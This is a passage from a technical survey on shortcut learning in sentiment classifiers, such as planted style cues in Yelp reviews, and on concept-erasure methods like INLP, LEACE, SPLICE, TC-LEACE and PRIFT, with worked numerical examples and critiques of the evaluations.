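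Poor rewrites could cause a drop even if the classifiers learned no shortcut. The five-star reviews in the anti-test are in Hemingway's style, and if terse prose mutes enthusiasm, they would be harder for any classifier to recognise. But the test sets stay the same while λ changes in training, so this difficulty should affect all three classifiers about equally. The drop for author style was only 7.2 points at λ = 0.6, so difficulty can explain at most roughly that much of the 27-point drop at λ = 1. The rest must come from the correlation in the training data.

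Another limitation is that Llama2-70b's imitation of Shakespeare is exaggerated, full of words like "hark" and "dost". Style differences between real reviewers are subtler, which makes them harder for a classifier to exploit but also harder for a debiasing method to find.

### Three methods built to resist shortcuts

Zhou and colleagues also tested three methods that their inventors had designed to resist spurious correlations. A2R and CR first select the part of the text that justifies the label, and then classify from that part alone. A2R selects whole sentences and CR selects single tokens. AFR retrains only the head of a fine-tuned BERT, with more weight on the examples that the first version got wrong. The table gives accuracy on the normal test and then on the anti-test, at λ = 1:

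| Method | "Honestly" | Country or city | Register | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard training | 63.4 → 36.4 | 65.0 → 38.1 | 60.8 → 41.5 | 60.4 → 33.3 |
| A2R | 53.3 → 43.6 | 50.5 → 50.1 | 51.0 → 21.2 | 48.7 → 16.1 |
| CR | 55.5 → 44.8 | 56.6 → 48.0 | 53.6 → 47.8 | 49.6 → 40.6 |
| AFR | 64.1 → 36.9 | 64.2 → 39.4 | 60.3 → 42.0 | 60.0 → 33.6 |

The planted country or city has almost no effect on A2R, which can leave out the separate sentence that contains it. A2R does worse than plain BERT on style, presumably because every sentence of a Shakespearean review is Shakespearean, so selecting sentences can't remove the style. This is a good argument for working on the embedding when the spurious attribute is a style.

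CR lost the least on style, but it started from a lower level. On register, it lost seven points on the normal test and gained six on the anti-test. Its macro F1 fell about twice as far as its accuracy, so performance dropped much more on some ratings than on others.

AFR barely differs from BERT, probably because reweighting needs counterexamples, and at λ = 1 there are no casual five-star reviews to give more weight to. An analysis of 100 test reviews using SHAP, a technique that divides a classifier's score among the tokens of the text, also found little difference between the two. In BERT, "honestly" added 1.58 on average to the score for five stars, while other tokens contributed almost nothing each. In AFR, it still added 1.51. Lowering λ to 0.8 cut BERT's figure to 0.53.

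### Two-label versions and their small test groups

Later debiasing papers need two labels and a few counterexamples in every group. Zhou and Zhu made such a set, Yelp-Author-Style, by keeping only the two-star and four-star reviews from the author-style data. They made a similar one from the beer reviews, with palate ratings of 0.6 and 1.0. The training groups are:

| Set | Low rating, usual cue | Low rating, other cue | High rating, other cue | High rating, usual cue |
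|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp-Author-Style | 684 (Hemingway) | 214 (Shakespeare) | 252 (Hemingway) | 660 (Shakespeare) |
| Beer | 477 (appearance) | 261 (aroma) | 65 (appearance) | 432 (aroma) |

In the Yelp set, style agrees with the rating in the usual way for 74% of the reviews. BERT with standard training scored 92.0% overall and 85.0% on its worst group, so it relied mostly on content. If both minority groups were at 85%, the other two would be at about 94%, and reversing the correlation would lower overall accuracy by only about five points, to about 87%, compared with a drop of 27 points in the five-star version. The correlation is weaker here, and two stars are much easier to tell from four than from three. On the beer set, BERT scored 95.4% overall and 90.0% on its worst group.

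With so little room for improvement, the size of the test groups matters. Zhou and Zhu give sizes only for the training groups, but the scores allow an estimate. All their overall accuracies on the Yelp set are multiples of 0.05 percentage points, which fits 2,000 test reviews. The worst-group scores fit groups of 240 and 231 reviews. For example, 85.00% is 204 out of 240, and 88.74% is 205 out of 231. Both sizes are close to the roughly 250 expected from the design, in which a quarter of the 1,000 reviews for each rating should have the unusual style.

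The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n reviews is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95% margin is about twice that. For an accuracy of 90%:

| Reviews in the group | Standard error | 95% margin | One review is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | ±8.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 235 | 2.0 points | ±3.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | ±1.9 points | 0.1 points |

The row for 235 describes Yelp-Author-Style. The row for 50 may describe the beer set, because worst-group scores of 90% and 92% would match 45 and 46 correct answers out of 50. Other sizes are also possible. A margin of error of one point would require about 3,500 reviews in the worst group alone.

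Worst-group accuracy is also biased slightly low, because it is the lowest of several noisy measurements. If two groups of 235 reviews both had a true accuracy of 90%, the lower of the two measured accuracies would average about 88.9%. Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment only once, so variation between training runs adds more noise. Comparing two methods on the same reviews cancels some of the noise, but a gain of one or two points on this set, like those reported for several debiasing methods, amounts to only two to five reviews.

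### Reviews that nobody has altered

Planted shortcuts show what a classifier can learn from biased data, but the evidence that classifiers learn such shortcuts from ordinary reviews is weaker. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for shortcuts based on subject matter. In their opening example, a classifier labels a complaint about an "overdressed and underwhelming" Thai steak as positive. Like the similar ice-cream case in *SCISSOR*, this is an illustration, not a measured result.

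For the measurement, ChatGPT marked which Yelp reviews mention food, service or price. The team then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and calculated a bias score for each subject:

bias = (accuracy on positive reviews with food − accuracy on positive reviews without food) − (accuracy on negative reviews with food − accuracy on negative reviews without food)

A classifier that tends to predict "positive" when a review mentions food gains accuracy on positive food reviews and loses it on negative ones, so its score is above zero. On unmodified Yelp, the score for food was 3.4 points. After the team removed every negative food review from the training data, the score rose only to 3.9.

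The "food means positive" shortcut is therefore small in ordinary Yelp data, and it may not be a shortcut at all. Reviews that mention service are more often negative, so a shortcut should push the score for service below zero, but it was 2.4 points above. If each of the four accuracies was measured on about 1,000 test reviews, the margin of error is close to three points. The classifier was also more accurate on food reviews (97.1%) than on the rest (93.9%).

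Some other cases look more serious. The score for music in IMDB film reviews was 12.1 points, although it fell to 8.3 when the team made the training data more one-sided, whereas a shortcut should make it rise. In CeBaB, a set of restaurant reviews with five possible ratings, the score for food rose from −0.7 to 14.9 when all food reviews in the training data were positive. As with the planted styles, the damage was much greater with five ratings than with two. Classifiers seem to rely on a shortcut mainly when the text itself leaves the label unclear.

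A correlation in the data does not prove that a classifier uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test this directly, in four steps:

1. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns, each in the form of a short piece of code that answers true or false for any text.
2. A statistical filter keeps the patterns that go with a label in two separate parts of the data.
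3. For each remaining pattern, GPT-4o rewrites texts so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same, and a second model checks the result.
4. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls clearly after the edit, the pattern counts as a shortcut that the classifier really uses.

On film reviews, this procedure found no spurious words that BERT relied on. The filter had selected ten words for each of two sentiment datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, all strongly linked to a label. Five of the SST-2 words and eight of the IMDB words occurred often enough to test, and removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than one percentage point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this because the words were ordinary sentiment words, which are part of the task. On MNLI, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, BERT used nine of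 the ten selected patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. On the CivilComments toxicity data, it used all ten, six of which contained identity terms.

The sentiment result is reassuring about single words, but it comes from one training run. It does not extend to style, because a pattern has to fit into a line of code and, as the two researchers point out, topic and style do not. The edits are also imperfect, as 94 of 100 accepted rewrites checked had kept the correct label.

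### When content is the shortcut for style

Conversely, a classifier meant to detect style may learn to recognise content instead, and several debiasing methods have to identify a style such as "formal" or "Shakespearean" before they can remove it. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured this with English Bible translations, which express the same passages in different styles. Their classifier, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, had to identify which translation a passage came from.

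They varied how many passages the translations share in the training data, using an overlap parameter

α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S),

where C is the passage, S is the translation, I(C; S) is the mutual information between them, and H(S) is the uncertainty about the translation before one sees the text. At α = 0, each passage occurs in only one translation, so recognising the passage is enough to name the translation. At α = 1, every passage occurs in all of them, and its content gives nothing away. In between, α is simply the share of each translation's passages that also occur in the others.

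With two translations, random guessing scores 50%. The accuracies were:

| Overlap in training | Test with the same overlap | Test with full overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 65.4% |
| 0.4 | 91.5% | 75.5% |
| 0.6 | 89.5% | 81.8% |
| 0.8 | 87.8% | 86.7% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 86.7% |

The classifier that scored best on its own kind of test had learned almost nothing about style. An ordinary test would have ranked the six classifiers in nearly the reverse of the correct order.

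Liu and colleagues also trained a probe on the classifiers' internal vectors to match a passage in one translation with the same passage in another. It succeeded more than 70% of the time for classifiers trained without overlap, and less than 10% of the time for those trained with full overlap. When content does not help predict the label, fine-tuning gradually removes most of it from the representation. A frozen encoder is not fine-tuned, so its embeddings keep the content.

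For debiasing reviews, this means examples of a style should come in matched pairs, as they do in the full GYAFC corpus. If the formal reviews were about restaurants and the casual ones about bars, a method that learned "formality" from them would also remove some of the topic. The study covers only one encoder and one unusual kind of text, so its exact figures will not carry over to reviews.

### Has scale reduced the reliance?

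BERT dates from 2018, and its results are best read as history. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned three Llama models, which were current in 2024. The table gives macro F1 on five-star Yelp, on the normal test and then on the anti-test, at λ = 1:

| Model | "Honestly" | Register | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (0.1 billion parameters) | 62.5 → 31.4 | 61.2 → 39.7 | 60.5 → 27.1 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 51.4 → 47.2 | 64.8 → 61.8 | 62.6 → 57.2 |
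| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 72.3 → 16.1 | 51.7 → 41.7 | 55.6 → 42.2 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 55.5 → 45.6 | 64.6 → 39.5 | 51.5 → 43.2 |

The Llama models usually lost less than BERT, but the larger Llama 2 did worse than the smaller one, and the newer Llama 3 lost 25 points on register. On Go Emotions, all three lost between 31 and 37 points on both style shortcuts.

These numbers are unreliable, however. The larger Llama 2's 56-point drop on "honestly" is not statistically significant by the team's own significance test, so the runs must have differed widely. The smaller Llama 2 had an accuracy of 71.9% on the normal "honestly" test but a macro F1 of only 51.4%, though the two should be close on a test with equal numbers of each rating. Perhaps some of its answers fell outside the five ratings and counted as extra labels.

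Other comparisons are just as mixed. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that larger pretrained models had better worst-group accuracy on MNLI, but size made no clear difference on a dataset of celebrity photographs. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, RoBERTa, which had more pretraining than BERT, ignored three of the MNLI patterns that misled BERT. But on CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, three points below BERT's. More pretraining seems to help with simple wording patterns, and much less with associations that are common in the pretraining text, such as the one between identity terms and abuse.

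Large language models can also classify from a prompt, without fine-tuning. Zhou, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 eight example reviews in which all the reviews about food were positive and all the rest were negative. Compared with balanced examples, this moved the bias score on Yelp by about one point, in the opposite direction from what a shortcut would cause. For price, the score moved by two points in the expected direction. Eight examples give a model little to learn a shortcut from, and a model given an instruction but no examples cannot pick up a correlation from labelled data.

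GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, and none of these experiments includes a leading model from 2025 or 2026. The evidence in favor of debiasing therefore comes mainly from small encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa.

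## Removing a labelled attribute by linear projection

Concept erasure changes embeddings so that classifiers can no longer predict a chosen attribute, such as formality, from them. The simplest methods treat the attribute as one or more directions in the embedding space and delete those directions. They need an attribute label for every training text to find the directions, but they don't need labels for new texts. The deletion is a single matrix multiplication plus a constant, and it works on the embedding of any new text from the same frozen encoder.

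Researchers usually check the result with a probe, a classifier trained on the embeddings to test whether the attribute is still there. Some erasure methods also use probes, which is a weakness.

### INLP: train a probe, delete its direction, repeat

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe to predict the attribute from the embeddings. Its weights form a vector w.
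2. Subtract from every embedding h its component along w, which gives h − w(w·h)/(w·w). The probe now gives every text the same score, so it is useless.
3. Train a new probe on the changed embeddings and delete its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common value.

INLP needs repeated rounds because information about an attribute is usually spread across many directions. In an experiment on gender in word embeddings, ten rounds lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 54.4%. Deleting ten directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between "she" and "he", lowered it only to 80.7%. But each round removes a dimension from the embedding. In another experiment, researchers trained 300 probes to remove gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies, which have only 768 dimensions.

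The team also tested INLP on the sentiment of tweets. The tweets were split evenly between happy and sad, and between African American English and Standard American English. They varied how many of the happy tweets were in African American English, ran INLP on a hidden layer of the classifier, and then retrained the final layer. In the table, the gap is the difference between the two dialects in how often the classifier recognises a given sentiment.

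| Happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

In the last row, INLP cut the gap by two thirds but lowered accuracy by 17 points, from 84% to 67%. Part of that drop presumably came from losing the shortcut of predicting sentiment from dialect, since the classifier scored only 76% when the two were unrelated. But 67% is well below 76%, so INLP also removed information about sentiment.

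### Why INLP can delete the sentiment

The 1,000 invented reviews from the beginning show how this happens. Of these, 90% are either positive and formal or negative and informal. Suppose the embedding has only two coordinates. The first, x1, is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The second, x2, is +1 for a formal review and −1 for an informal one. The coordinates are equal in 90% of reviews and opposite in 10%, so their correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

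The best probe for style uses x2, so INLP deletes it. The remaining coordinate, x1, encodes only sentiment but still predicts style 90% of the time. Since this is far above the 50% expected from guessing, INLP runs a second round and deletes x1, leaving every review with the same embedding, (0, 0).

Ravfogel and colleagues proposed a refinement that helps here. In each round, they train the probe only on texts that share one randomly chosen task label. Among the positive reviews, x1 is always +1, so only x2 can help to predict style. Once x2 is removed, no probe predicts style better than always guessing the most common one, so INLP stops and leaves sentiment intact. However, they already used this refinement in the tweet experiment. Real embeddings do not store sentiment and dialect in separate coordinates, so deleting one still damages the other.

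### LEACE: equal means in one step

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaced the iterative procedure with a formula. The formula is based on a theorem that linear probes do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class of the attribute has the same mean embedding.

If the formal and informal reviews have the same mean embedding, no linear probe can have a lower loss than one that ignores the embedding. A linear probe gives a text with embedding h the score s = w·h + b, so the average score of a class with mean embedding m is w·m + b. Classes with the same mean therefore have the same average score, whatever w and b are. The usual training losses are convex in the score, so the average loss over a class is at least as high as the loss at the class's average score (Jensen's inequality). Giving every text that average score, regardless of its embedding, therefore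 yields a loss no higher than the probe's. If the means differ, a small weight along the difference lowers the standard loss, so equal means are also necessary.

Many linear maps make the means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the embeddings least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all embeddings. The matrix W "whitens" the space, so that all directions have the same variance and none are correlated. P keeps only the directions that covary with the attribute after whitening, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For an attribute z with two values, the formula simplifies to

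r(h) = h − d · [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)] / [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings and d is the vector of covariances between each coordinate and z. This removes a single dimension. In general, LEACE removes at most one dimension fewer than the attribute has values. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information behind.

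A simpler one-step method removes the direction between the two class means from the embeddings. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that it blocks linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbs the similarities between other words less. This method moves the embeddings somewhat further than LEACE does, with a mean squared distance of 1.78 compared with 1.64 in the two-coordinate example.

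### What LEACE does to the two coordinates

In the example, μ is zero, Σ has ones on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, and d = (0.8, 1). Then dᵀΣ⁻¹h is x2, and dᵀΣ⁻¹d is 1. LEACE subtracts (0.8, 1) · x2, which turns (x1, x2) into (x1 − 0.8 x2, 0).

| Group | Share of reviews | x1 | x2 | x1 − 0.8 x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, formal | 45% | +1 | +1 | +0.2 |
| Positive, informal | 5% | +1 | −1 | +1.8 |
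| Negative, formal | 5% | −1 | +1 | −1.8 |
| Negative, informal | 45% | −1 | −1 | −0.2 |

The formal reviews now average 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0, and so do the informal ones. Unlike INLP, LEACE has kept the sign of the sentiment, but the covariance between sentiment and the remaining coordinate has fallen from 1 to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.36.

The theorem is about loss and does not limit accuracy. The sign of the result still matches the style of 90% of the reviews, because sentiment matches style in 90% of them. A probe trained in the usual way does not find this rule, because the exceptions lie nine times as far from zero as the other reviews, and their large losses cancel the small gains on the rest.

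The weaker covariance matters once the embedding is noisy, as real ones are. Suppose x1 also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The LEACE formula stays the same, and the accuracy for sentiment becomes:

| Linear head trained on | Common groups | Rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2, no debiasing | 99.5% | 92.7% |
| x1 only | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| LEACE result | 65.5% | over 99.9% |

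LEACE has reversed the bias. The common reviews now lie so close to the boundary that noise often pushes them across it, and worst-group accuracy is much lower than with no debiasing. The example exaggerates the problem because it has only one noisy coordinate for sentiment and a strong correlation.

Belrose and colleagues used BERT embeddings of the biographies to predict which of 28 professions a person has. Erasing gender lowered accuracy slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%, and reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084. Those figures apparently come from the original head. After the team retrained the head on the erased embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. LEACE equalises the mean embeddings of men and women overall, not within each profession, so a new head can probably still pick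 up gender differences among nurses, for example. This weakens the main argument for changing the embedding, that one repair should protect every head trained later.

### Erasing the source and language of documents

Erasure has worked best in tasks that use only the distances between embeddings, without training a head on them. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) examines collections that combine texts from several sources. If a political scientist clusters senators' tweets together with bill summaries, many clusters will just separate the tweets from the summaries. Fan and colleagues used LEACE to erase the source, or the language in multilingual collections, from the embeddings of ten encoders.

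They tried two kinds of task. In the first, they sorted newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders into 21 clusters and compared these with 21 policy topics that people had assigned. Purity is the share of documents that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. In the other, each document had a counterpart about the same event, such as a Swiss court ruling summarised in German and Italian. Recall@1 is the share of documents whose nearest neighbour is that counterpart. The table gives some of the largest and smallest gains:

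| Task | Encoder | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and newspapers by topic | GIST-small | Purity | 0.380 | 0.549 |
| Bills and newspapers by topic | E5-large | Purity | 0.224 | 0.373 |
| Executive orders and newspapers by topic | E5-small | Purity | 0.289 | 0.290 |
| US Supreme Court cases, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | GIST-large | Recall@1 | 0.305 | 0.414 |
| Swiss rulings, German and Italian | E5-large | Recall@1 | 0.175 | 0.826 |
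| Swiss rulings, German and Italian | MiniLM | Recall@1 | 0.003 | 0.023 |

Nearly every combination of encoder and dataset improved. The gains were largest where the unwanted attribute dominated the embeddings. In the German and French rulings, for example, the direction with the most variance separated the two languages almost perfectly. Erasure can't add information missing from the embeddings, so MiniLM, which handles German and Italian poorly, remained almost useless.

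Fan and colleagues also checked for side effects by applying erasers fitted on the political and legal texts to unrelated retrieval and similarity benchmarks, where the scores hardly changed. This is reassuring, but the test was not a hard one, because an eraser for two sources deletes only one direction out of several hundred. Belrose and colleagues found that deleting small random subspaces from language models also did little or no harm. Erasure is more likely to damage information that correlates with the erased attribute in the data at hand, and the improved clusters are better evidence about that risk.

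Erasing the outlet brought no improvement on English news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles each. The method also needs labels, and the team tried to generate the attributes automatically without success. A developer without style labels would need another way to find the direction to remove, such as a prompt that describes the style.

### Protecting the task

LEACE does not use the task label. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) address this in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* by requiring that the covariance between the embedding and the task label stay exactly the same. They call the method SPLICE, and later papers call it SPLINCE.

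In the example, SPLICE multiplies the LEACE result by 1/0.36, or about 2.8. This restores the covariance with sentiment to 1 and puts the common reviews at ±0.56 and the rare ones at ±5, but their relative positions do not change. A head could achieve the same effect by making its weight 2.8 times larger. More generally, Holsteg and colleagues prove that if a developer retrains a linear head without a penalty on large weights, all projections that delete the same directions lead to the same predictions.

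SPLICE can therefore help only if the head is fixed or trained with a penalty on large weights. The team tested heads trained with this penalty on biographies, with gender as the attribute, and on toxic comments in English, German and French, with language as the attribute. Attribute and label were uncorrelated in the test sets. As their correlation in the training data grew, SPLICE beat LEACE in average and worst-group accuracy. The benefit was clearer with a fixed head. In the language model Llama 2 7B, both methods removed most of the influence of gender stereotypes on the choice between "he" and "she". The influence of real gender information, as in "waitress", fell by about a quarter under LEACE but rose by about half under SPLICE.

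He, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that equalising the overall means is the wrong target. They prove that whenever label and attribute are correlated, an eraser that does this must either lose the linear task signal or leave the attribute readable within at least one task class. This applies to SPLICE as well as LEACE. In the review data, formal reviews are 90% positive and informal ones 10% positive, so if positive reviews score higher than negative ones, the formal reviews should have the higher average. LEACE forces the two averages to be equal, which is possible only if style changes the score of reviews with the same sentiment. In the table, formal positive reviews are at 0.2 and informal positive ones at 1.8.

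Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), equalises the means of the attribute's classes within each task class. It uses the LEACE formula with a vector d calculated separately from each task class, and deletes up to two directions. In the example, it turns (x1, x2) into (x1, 0.8 x1). This keeps all the sentiment information, and the second coordinate contains only the style information that sentiment already implies. Fitting TC-LEACE requires task and attribute labels for every training text, but new texts need no labels.

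He and colleagues tested this on images rather than text. The task was to detect a collapsed lung in 19,237 chest X-rays, and the attribute was a chest tube, which usually means that a doctor has already treated the condition. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance:

| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
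| Collapsed lung, linear head | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis, best probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear head's loss and left no more information about the tube than LEACE did. After LEACE, treated patients were harder to diagnose than untreated ones, the same reversal as in the noisy example. On 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, TC-LEACE helped only where the two attributes were strongly correlated, and the average gain was not statistically significant in the team's test.

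The conditional target seems right for spurious correlations in reviews. A sentiment classifier should treat formal and informal praise alike, and it does no harm if its positive predictions include more formal reviews. But the evidence from X-rays may not carry over to text.

### Nonlinear probes and nonlinear erasure

Linear erasure hides an attribute from linear probes only. In the example, the reviews' values after LEACE are −1.8 (formal), −0.2 (informal), 0.2 (formal) and 1.8 (informal), so a probe with three thresholds recovers the style of every review. On real word embeddings, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear probe's accuracy in predicting gender to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

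How much nonlinear traces of the attribute matter depends on the purpose of removing it. Someone who wants to keep the attribute secret has to guard against any kind of probe. A developer who only wants to stop a linear head from using a shortcut can often tolerate these traces. A neural network head can use them, although in the X-ray study switching to one also avoided most of the accuracy loss.

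Nonlinear erasure tries to make the embedding statistically independent of the attribute, so that no probe can predict the attribute from it. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that running linear erasure in a richer space of nonlinear features doesn't achieve this, because it blocks only probes that are linear in those particular features. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to minimise the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a sum of squared covariances between smooth functions of the embedding and functions of the attribute. With a suitable choice of functions, HSIC is zero only if the embedding and attribute are independent. To preserve other information, each network's output must also keep a high HSIC with the original embedding and, if available, with the task label.

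Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, protect the remaining information differently. An encoder network compresses the embedding x into a new vector e(x), and a decoder has to rebuild x from e(x) and the attribute label c. The training loss is

‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(x), c),

where d is the decoder and λ sets how strictly to erase. Because the decoder gets the label separately, e(x) does not need to contain it. The vector e(x) then replaces the embedding. The table compares this autoencoder with Obliviator on the biographies, at settings where a probe for gender does only slightly better than chance or, for Llama, somewhat better. The Obliviator column covers versions with and without access to the profession labels.

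| Embeddings from | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

On tweets, where the task was sentiment and the attribute was race (inferred from dialect), the autoencoder also kept more sentiment information than Obliviator when both had removed most of the attribute. The autoencoder used no sentiment labels.

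Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction together with full independence removes the attribute and keeps everything else. But the proof assumes that everything else is independent of the attribute to begin with. This assumption fails in biased reviews, where sentiment correlates with style, and they acknowledge that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are then incompatible. Their simulation suggests that small departures from the assumption do little harm, but a correlation of 0.8 is not a small one.

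Other researchers are cautious about guarantees. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) learn a projection that makes the whole distributions of the attribute's classes overlap, and they call the problem largely open. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a function that erases perfectly, but only if the embeddings take finitely many values and their distribution is known. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can defeat every nonlinear probe without damaging the embedding, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

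### Why probe accuracy is weak evidence

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, make the more basic objection that a probe for style learns any feature that helps predict style, including sentiment. They prove that this can happen even when the style features alone would give 100% accuracy, because adding the sentiment features can separate the classes by a wider margin.

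The two-coordinate example shows a similar effect. Suppose the probe minimises squared error plus a penalty of 0.1 times the squared length of its weight vector. It gives x2 a weight of 0.81 and x1 a weight of 0.14, although x2 alone predicts style perfectly. Deleting this direction leaves a multiple of x1 − 0.17 x2. The coordinate that remains after one round of INLP therefore mixes sentiment and style, and later rounds can't separate them.

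Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers that had no shortcut to remove. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on data in which the attribute never varied, so the classifier could not learn to rely on it. Then they ran INLP with data in which attribute and label were correlated, and kept the head fixed. A sound method would have left the classifiers unchanged, but accuracy fell below 60% on tweet sentiment, and it fell to chance on detecting contradictions between sentences, at every level of correlation they tried. Stopping early did not solve the problem, because on an artificial dataset where attribute and label agreed 80% of the time, the classifier relied more on the attribute when its accuracy began to drop than it had before INLP.

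Several methods answer parts of this objection. *Shielded Representations* (2023) keeps the loop but replaces the linear probe with a neural network and moves each embedding along that network's gradient, so the embedding does not lose a dimension every round. LEACE trains no probe and applies only one projection, and Belrose and colleagues cite the damage done by INLP as a reason to prefer it. This solves the problem of repeated deletion, but not the problem of correlated features. The vector d = (0.8, 1) that LEACE deletes in the example also has a large sentiment component, which comes from the correlation in the data, not from a badly trained probe. TC-LEACE and the per-class version of INLP address the problem of correlated features directly.

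Probe accuracy is still not a reliable measure of success. A probe scores 90% even after deleting x2, which removes the style coordinate completely. LEACE reduces a trained linear probe to chance, but the style of every review can still be recovered. On the data used to fit LEACE, the probe fails by construction, so its failure there is not evidence of success.

Kumar and colleagues recommend evaluating the task classifier instead. Their spuriousness score is |1 − A/A*|, where A is the classifier's accuracy on the rare groups and A* is the same accuracy for a classifier that never learned the shortcut. If A is 60% and A* is 90%, the score is 0.33. But the score would miss the reversed bias in the noisy example, where LEACE raises accuracy on the rare groups to almost 100% and the score is only 0.02. The bias does show up in worst-group accuracy, which is 65.5%.

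## Removing a style described in a prompt

LEACE and INLP need style labels, but a developer without them can describe the style in a sentence and use that sentence's embedding as the direction to remove. Gao and colleagues use this idea in PRIFT (Prototype-guided debiasing using Robust Invariant Feature Transformations). On Yelp-Author-Style, the two-label set of reviews rewritten in the style of Hemingway or Shakespeare, PRIFT scored 91.15% on the worst group, versus 85.00% for standard training. But its projection does not remove the style, and inconsistent numbers in the paper make some of the other gains hard to judge.

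### From a sentence to a debiased embedding

PRIFT uses the frozen encoder E5-base-v2, whose developers trained it to give related texts similar embeddings. The method has six steps:

1. The developer writes one sentence for each style, such as "A text written in the style of Hemingway". The encoder turns it into a vector, which PRIFT scales to length 1. Call it v.
2. The same encoder embeds each review as a vector h, also scaled to length 1.
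3. PRIFT assigns each review to a style. If there are no style labels, it picks the style whose prompt vector is nearest to the review.
4. The inner product α = h·v measures how far the review points in the direction of its style's prompt. PRIFT averages α over all training reviews of that style, positive and negative together, to get the style mean ᾱ.
5. The debiased embedding is ĥ = h − λ(α − ᾱ)v, where λ sets the strength. PRIFT then rescales ĥ to length 1.
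6. A linear head learns to predict the label from ĥ. Prompts such as "a Yelp review expressing negative" supply its starting weights, and a procedure called Group DRO gives more weight to groups with a high loss.

Gao and colleagues call step 5 a centred projection, because it measures α from the mean of the style. A new review goes through steps 2 to 5 with the stored means, so PRIFT adds almost no computation beyond running the encoder. The developer doesn't have to label styles, but still has to know which attribute is spurious and be able to describe it.

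### The style stays in the embedding

Suppose two Hemingway reviews have α values of 0.30 and 0.10, the mean for the style is 0.20, and λ is 1. PRIFT subtracts 0.10 times v from the first review and adds 0.10 times v to the second. Since v has length 1, both reviews end up with an α of 0.20. With λ = 0.5, they would end up at 0.25 and 0.15.

The variation among Hemingway reviews has disappeared, but their average is still 0.20. The mean of the whole embedding also stays the same for both the Hemingway and the Shakespeare reviews, apart from a small effect of the rescaling, because the deviations α − ᾱ within each style add up to zero. By the theorem behind LEACE, a linear probe can detect an attribute whenever the class means differ, so a linear head can still use the style.

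The projection can even make the style easier to detect. Add two Shakespeare reviews to the example, and assume for simplicity that the two prompt vectors are perpendicular. PRIFT moves the Shakespeare reviews only along the Shakespeare vector, so their values along the Hemingway vector do not change:

| Review | Along the Hemingway vector, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hemingway 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
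| Hemingway 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shakespeare 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
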